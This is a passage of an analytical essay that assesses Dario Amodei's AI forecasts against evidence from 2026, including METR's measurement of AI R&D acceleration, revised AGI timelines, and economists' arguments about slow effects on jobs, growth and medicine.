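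METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, so the redactions do not suggest that Anthropic dictated the result. But from the published numbers alone, a reader could reasonably believe in anything from a slight speed-up to a very large one. METR's *Review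 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The finding counts against Marcus's view in late 2025 that scaling had reached diminishing returns. It counts less against his narrower claim that pure scaling will not be enough, because the extra progress seems to have come largely from better methods. But that claim gives little reason to doubt Amodei's timeline, since AI can meet his definition by any method.

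Doubling the pace of progress would take far more than twice the research labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimated that progress in algorithms would have to be two to three times as fast. For example, if algorithms and computing power each used to add one unit of progress a year, and computing power still adds one, algorithms must add three to raise the total from two to four. She then assumed that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour. Two to three times the progress would then need four to nine times the labour. Because good ideas also get harder to find, she settled on about tenfold, close to the twelvefold that staff reported.

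This fits Greenblatt's old rule of thumb, a guess that engineers working ten times faster would make AI progress about 70% faster. If AI caused 80% of the 90% speedup that METR measured, it made progress 72% faster. The numbers are rough, and Cotra derived her estimate from METR's, so the match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that Greenblatt understood how engineering speed affects progress and was wrong mainly about when engineers would become that fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

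The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within days of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Previously, the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

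The group's simple extrapolations mostly put the arrival of the AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their main model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, and a later date when they added a condition about the slower pace in May. But even the most aggressive version of that model, less than three months old, had given a probability of under 4% to a speed-up as large as METR's estimate implied. The group could not say with confidence why the model had been wrong, which is a reason to treat its new dates with caution.

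AI that beats experts at virtually everything is closer to Amodei's definition than an automated AI researcher is. So even these forecasters only moderately support Anthropic's "late 2026 or early 2027", and their dates better fit Amodei's June 2026 window of mid-2027 to mid-2028. Cotra and the AI Futures Project both reasoned from METR's result, so their forecasts don't independently confirm it. If the redacted evidence is weaker than METR thought, all three would have to move their estimates back.

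Others moved less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The researcher Ege Erdil has disagreed with Amodei much more. In an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that AI able to do all remote work was still decades away, though this was more than a year before METR's assessment.

### How close the systems of late 2026 come

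Amodei's definition requires a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and it is hard to argue that AI still falls short in mathematics. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. A computer verified the proof in Lean, a language for checking mathematics, and *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Carl Franzen's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (VentureBeat, 2026) described other results from the same ten days, including proofs that separated major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty, but noted that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

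Mathematics is an unusually favourable field because an AI can use a proof checker to find out at once whether it has made a mistake. The definition also includes writing extremely good novels, which no comparable tool can check. AI meets the requirement in mathematics and comes close in much of programming, but there is less evidence that it does so in "most relevant fields".

The definition also requires AI to be more skilled than the best humans at anything a person can do through a computer, and the evidence here is weaker. In his April post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt wrote that AI had poor judgment in many fields, especially those where companies cannot easily train it by trial and error, and that this hurt the quality of its code even when the instructions were precise. Newer models may have improved, but to meet his test for white-collar work, a system would need judgment as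 good as a professional's.

Consistency is also a problem. Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on easily checked software tasks that take a person years, but 90% of the time only on those that take hours or days. A gap that wide would support Marcus's complaint about reliability, though it was a forecast, not a measurement.

AI partly meets the requirement to work alone for days or weeks. It can on software that is easy to check, but Greenblatt had to remind his agents of their priorities and stop them from finishing early. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode that predates METR's assessment, treated the gap between clean and messy tasks as one of the biggest open questions in forecasting. Researchers have tried to measure this gap by having AI manage a real café and shop, where it deals with staff, suppliers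 and official paperwork.

The remaining properties are harder to judge. Copies of a model can already divide up a software project, but there is little public evidence that any company could run millions of copies of its best model at 10 to 100 times human speed. Controlling laboratory equipment through a computer may depend as much on whether the equipment is connected and the model is allowed to use it as on the model's intelligence. The systems of late 2026 fall short of powerful AI, and they do not yet pass any of Greenblatt's three tests.

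Amodei also made an earlier, much more modest forecast, whose deadline of August 2026 has passed. In August 2023 he told Patel that within two or three years a model could seem like a generally well-educated person, even to someone who talked to it for an hour or so. He was right about written conversation, or very nearly. The best models can discuss almost any subject at that level for an hour, and people are now as likely to recognise them because they know too much as because they make a foolish mistake.

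Amodei said only that it "could" happen, so he earns less credit than for a firm prediction. If he meant 50%, he outscores a hypothetical sceptic who said 10% by log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 2.3 bits, roughly twice what he lost on the coding forecast. Both percentages are assumptions, but the outcome shows that his dates have not always been too early.

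## Why economists expect slower effects on jobs, growth and medicine

In February 2026 Patel told Amodei that his 2023 forecast about conversation had come true. Patel was still unsatisfied, because he had expected a system that could talk like an educated person to also automate large parts of white-collar work. Economists who doubt Amodei mostly argue from this gap between what AI can do and how much work it has automated. They can accept his dates for the technology and still think that jobs, growth and medicine will change much later.

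### Half of entry-level office jobs

Amodei made his best-known economic forecast in a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In his January 2026 essay, which Axios quoted, he wrote that AI "will disrupt" half of these jobs within one to five years.

The second version is firmer because "could" became "will", but weaker because "wipe out" became "disrupt", and a job can be disrupted without disappearing. It also has no unemployment figure. The first prediction runs to May 2030 and the second to January 2031, so the only test available now is whether the labour market is moving in the direction he described.

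The unemployment figure implies more job losses than the claim about entry-level jobs. Suppose entry-level office jobs make up a tenth of all jobs, half of them vanish, and nobody who loses one finds other work. Unemployment would rise by about five points, from its June 2026 level of 4.2% to a little over 9%. Reaching 20% would also require heavy job losses among experienced or manual workers.

Amodei's account of how AI affects jobs has also changed, according to Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. In May 2026 Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

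Higher productivity can preserve jobs or cut them, depending on demand. If 100 paralegals become ten times as productive and clients want ten times as much legal work, all 100 keep their jobs. If clients want only three times as much, the firm needs 30. Employers also have some influence over the outcome. Fortune reported that Amodei, in his January essay, urged AI companies to steer customers towards doing more with the same staff, though he expected the market to produce job cuts as well.

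### Why a capable model takes years to change a firm

If an insurer buys a model that can settle an ordinary claim as well as a trained clerk, very little changes on the first day. The insurer has to redesign its forms, software and approval rules, which were all built for clerks. It then needs people to check a sample of the decisions, because a model that wrongly pays one claim in fifty could cost more than it saves. Its lawyers must settle who is liable when the model wrongly refuses a claim, and the regulator may have a view on that. The clerks need training for the remaining disputes and unusual cases.

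Even after all this, the work people still have to do limits the total output, as it does for Anthropic's engineers. If AI instantly does 80% of the work on a claim, but people still have to visit damaged houses and argue with builders, the office can handle at most five times as many claims (1/0.2). A smarter model won't raise that limit unless it takes over some of the remaining 20%. In the Hoover Institution's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Chad Jones asked whether such bottlenecks will sharply limit growth over the next two decades.

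Economists usually cite electricity as the precedent. Testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (2026) described how factories before electrification were laid out around one large engine, which drove every machine through belts. Electric motors allowed a different kind of factory, but most of the gain came only after owners chose to redesign the building and the work.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made the most complete version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate inventing a method from building products that use it, and both from the slower process of people and institutions adapting to those products. They think only invention has sped up much. They expect the full effects to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and they expect many jobs to turn into supervising AI. They also warn against counting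 users, since someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts the same as someone who works with it all day.

In his interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse people use when the model can't do the job. He argued that an AI can read a company's entire message history in minutes, and that a firm that has vetted one copy can hire a thousand more. Hiring a person is slower and riskier, yet firms do it constantly and pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages worldwide. If AI workers were as good as human ones, Patel argued, firms should adopt them faster than they hire people.

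This is a good objection, but it weakens Amodei's case at least as much as the economists'. If firms would quickly hire an AI that could do a job, then slow adoption is evidence that AI can't yet do it. Firms' slowness and AI's limits probably both contribute, and adoption figures alone can't show how much each does.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise productivity by a total of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that he expected AI to affect (4.6%) by the average cost saving on those tasks (14.4%).

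Each of the two inputs comes from multiplying two numbers. Acemoglu took about 20% of tasks as exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those within the decade, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. He took labour savings of about 27% on these tasks, and labour makes up a little over half of their cost, which gives a cost saving of 14.4%. The table compares his inputs with higher, hypothetical ones to show how much the answer depends on them.

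| Input | Acemoglu, 2024 | Higher, for illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 50% |
| Exposed tasks worth automating within ten years | 23% | 50% |
| Labour saved on those tasks | 27% | 50% |
| Labour's share of their cost | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.7% |

The models of 2026 have made at least two of the inputs out of date. The 27% came from experiments with the chatbots of 2022 and 2023, which helped people write and answer customers' questions but could not carry out a software project alone. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a custom system. A general model now does many jobs at a much lower price. The exposure figure is probably too low as well, though no one knows by how much.

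Other economists had doubted these inputs from the start. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different assumptions into the same formula in 2024 and got a median forecast of about 0.68% a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's rate.

Even that is far below what Amodei expects. He told Patel that the economy might grow by 10% to 20% a year. No plausible inputs to this formula produce such a figure, because the formula counts only the savings from doing existing tasks more cheaply. It leaves out new products and new science, including the faster AI research that METR measured at Anthropic. So the two men disagree less about the arithmetic than about whether AI will mainly cut the cost of today's work or invent things nobody could make before.

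Acemoglu's tone about the models has changed more than his forecast. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) reprints Acemoglu's statement from October that current models undoubtedly have "impressive capabilities". But in his July 2026 essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, he still expected AI to be able to completely replace less than 5% of work over the next ten years. He thought AI was a long way from the reliability and generality needed to automate whole jobs. He compared it with speech recognition, which was already 95% accurate in a 1997 product but brought consumers little benefit for two decades.

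His 2024 forecast runs to 2034, and the statistics so far can't test it. Statisticians routinely revise national figures by more than 0.07% a year, so a gain of that size is too small to find, and one several times larger would still be hard to find.

### What the labour and growth figures show

The clearest sign of trouble is among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford studied records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). After adjusting for changes that affected each firm as a whole, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to workers of the same age in less exposed occupations. Older workers in the most exposed occupations saw no such fall. The adjustment makes problems at particular firms a less likely explanation,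 but other causes could still have contributed, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom in software.

Brynjolfsson does not think this is the start of a general collapse in employment. According to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), he said in August 2026 that "there is still no sign of economy-wide job destruction," though he still expected effects on entry-level jobs.

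Peter McCrory, head of economics at Amodei's own company, Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment, as Lichtenberg reported. He found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among workers in less exposed jobs. No occupation in the government's classification had all its tasks covered by Claude. However, he also found that hiring of young people into exposed jobs had weakened over the past year.

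McCrory's result and the Stanford one conflict less than they first appear to, because official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who never got a first job as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer, so a freeze on junior hiring would show up in payrolls first. McCrory also said he did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher by July 2027, at least not because of AI.

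Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They reviewed the evidence, mostly as of June, and called the effects on the labour market small and somewhat mixed. They saw some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and thought most of the transition still lay ahead. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI.

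Layoff announcements are weak evidence that AI is already replacing workers on a large scale. Employers cited AI as the reason for nearly 55,000 American layoffs in 2025, the Miami Herald reported, but well over a million Americans lose their jobs in an ordinary month. Companies may also prefer blaming AI to admitting that sales are weak. Marcus describes what he calls "the Klarna effect", in which firms boast about replacing staff with AI and then hire people back.

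So far, then, Amodei has been right about who would be affected first. Nothing yet suggests effects on the scale he described, but most of these figures predate the models released in the autumn.

The effect on growth is easier to measure, but it comes mostly from building AI rather than using it. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the boom in data centres. He estimated that by the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. He assumed that three-quarters of the spending went on imports, which do not add to American output, and found that the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. When he included the accompanying rise in share prices, he found that GDP was 0.6% higher and unemployment about 0.3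 percentage points lower.

Furman left any gains from using AI out of the model. He believes these gains have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". His estimate therefore doesn't test Amodei's forecast of what AI will do once firms have absorbed it. But it does show that a construction boom and rising share prices can make the use of AI look more important to today's economy than it has been.

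Carollo and colleagues found that AI adoption was growing rapidly among both consumers and firms, but that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. Anthropic's revenue growth is the best evidence that AI is spreading faster than electricity did. Amodei told Patel that revenue had grown about tenfold a year, reaching $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was running at about $67 billion a year. Few companies have ever grown that fast. But $67 billion is still only about 0.13% of Patel's figure for the world's wage bill, and some of it may come from customers paying for experiments that they will abandon.

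### The one-person billion-dollar company

At Anthropic's developer conference in May 2025, an interviewer asked Amodei when the first billion-dollar company with a single human employee would appear. He answered 2026, so the forecast can't be marked wrong until that year ends.

Whether Amodei's prediction of a one-person billion-dollar company comes true may depend on definitions he did not supply. A billion-dollar valuation would be less remarkable than a billion dollars in annual sales, because it takes only a few investors who agree on a price. A founder who relies on dozens of contractors is the only employee on paper, but that is hardly what the prediction was about. A fair reading would require a company worth a billion dollars in which AI does most of the work that staff would otherwise do.

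In either case, the forecast is a poor guide to the wider economy. One such company would show that AI can replace employees when a founder designs the business around it from the start. Replacing employees is much harder for the insurer, which has to work with its old forms and satisfy its regulator.

### Curing four diseases in a decade

Medicine has the same gap between discovery and use, with longer delays. According to *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said in a video for investors in Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Anthropic's seven founders, including Amodei, were more careful in their letter to investors, writing that AI could bring cures "within reach" and would "potentially" cure such diseases.

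The video also went beyond his earlier statements. Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026) reported that in September he spoke of curing most diseases within five to ten years. In his October 2024 essay, he counted the years only from the arrival of powerful AI and set a different goal for each disease, as EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) pointed out. If powerful AI arrived in mid-2028, the end of his June window, five to ten more years would end between 2033 and 2038. "Less than a decade" from November 2026 means before November 2036, which excludes the last part of that range and no longer depends on when powerful AI arrives.

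Doctors and drug developers objected at once to the idea of curing all these diseases in ten years, and Marcus (2026) collected their replies in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*. Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, thought it would be amazing but "not likely". He wrote that the "map of biology is still largely a blank page" and that proof from randomised trials in people takes longer than anything else. He expected steady, incremental progress. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who is very optimistic about AI in health care, called the idea impossible. Constantin reported that Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, agreed with Topol.

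Even a highly intelligent model can't work out from existing papers how a cell behaves if nobody has measured it, so someone has to run the experiment. Rich Law, another critic, thought usable data existed for less than 1% of biology. AI could help choose the most informative experiments and control the equipment that runs them, but it can't speed up the cells themselves, as Amodei accepted in 2024.

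Law also allowed five to eight years for clinical trials. At that speed, a drug would have to enter trials between late 2028 and late 2031 to reach patients before November 2036. If powerful AI arrived by mid-2028, it would have between a few months and a little over three years to find the drug, so a few cures within the decade are conceivable even without faster trials. Curing everything on the list would be harder, because about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail and each of the four names covers many separate conditions. A drug to prevent Alzheimer's might also need years of follow-up to show that it worked.

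In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei reasonably argued that many clinical trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect a small benefit. A drug that cured most patients would show its effect in a far smaller trial. Smaller trials would speed up treatment for people who are already ill more than prevention.

He has no such answer on distribution. He told Patel in February that health workers were still trying to eradicate polio in the remotest places, although a vaccine had existed for 50 years. Polio is his example of the hardest case, but a disease becomes a relic of the past only when almost nobody has it. By that standard, the November claim will very probably prove wrong, even if AI discovers several cures on time.

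### "Fast, but not infinitely fast"

Amodei agrees with more of the diffusion argument than his statements on jobs and disease suggest. In the Patel interview, he said that the models' abilities are growing fast and that their spread through the economy is also fast but comes later. He said Anthropic's coding tool takes minutes to install, yet large companies adopt it months after start-ups do. At large companies, lawyers and security teams have to approve it, and executives have to explain the purchase to managers two levels down. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but "not infinitely fast".

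Patel tested this against Anthropic's own spending by asking why the company didn't buy as much computing power as possible if a country of geniuses was a year or two away. Amodei replied that a company has to order data centres a year or two before it needs them. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, he said, it would reach $1 trillion a year at the end of 2027, and Anthropic could buy computing power to match. But if it did so and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Growth that arrived a year late would also ruin the company.

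His caution makes sense given the odds he stated. He put the chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years at 90% or more, but said his hunch that it would arrive in one to two years, or perhaps one to three, was "50/50". At those odds, if he staked the company on the early date, he would lose it about half the time. The purchases would look hypocritical only if he were nearly certain of 2027. They suggest readers should treat his earliest dates as an even bet at most, which is less confidence than "we expect" conveyed to the White House.

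Patel thought such caution would also make sense for someone who expected AI to take ten years to earn trillions. Amodei disagreed and gave a forecast economists can check. He found it hard to see how the industry could fail to reach trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030. In his slowest plausible case, the country of geniuses arrives in 2028 and revenue takes two more years to reach trillions.
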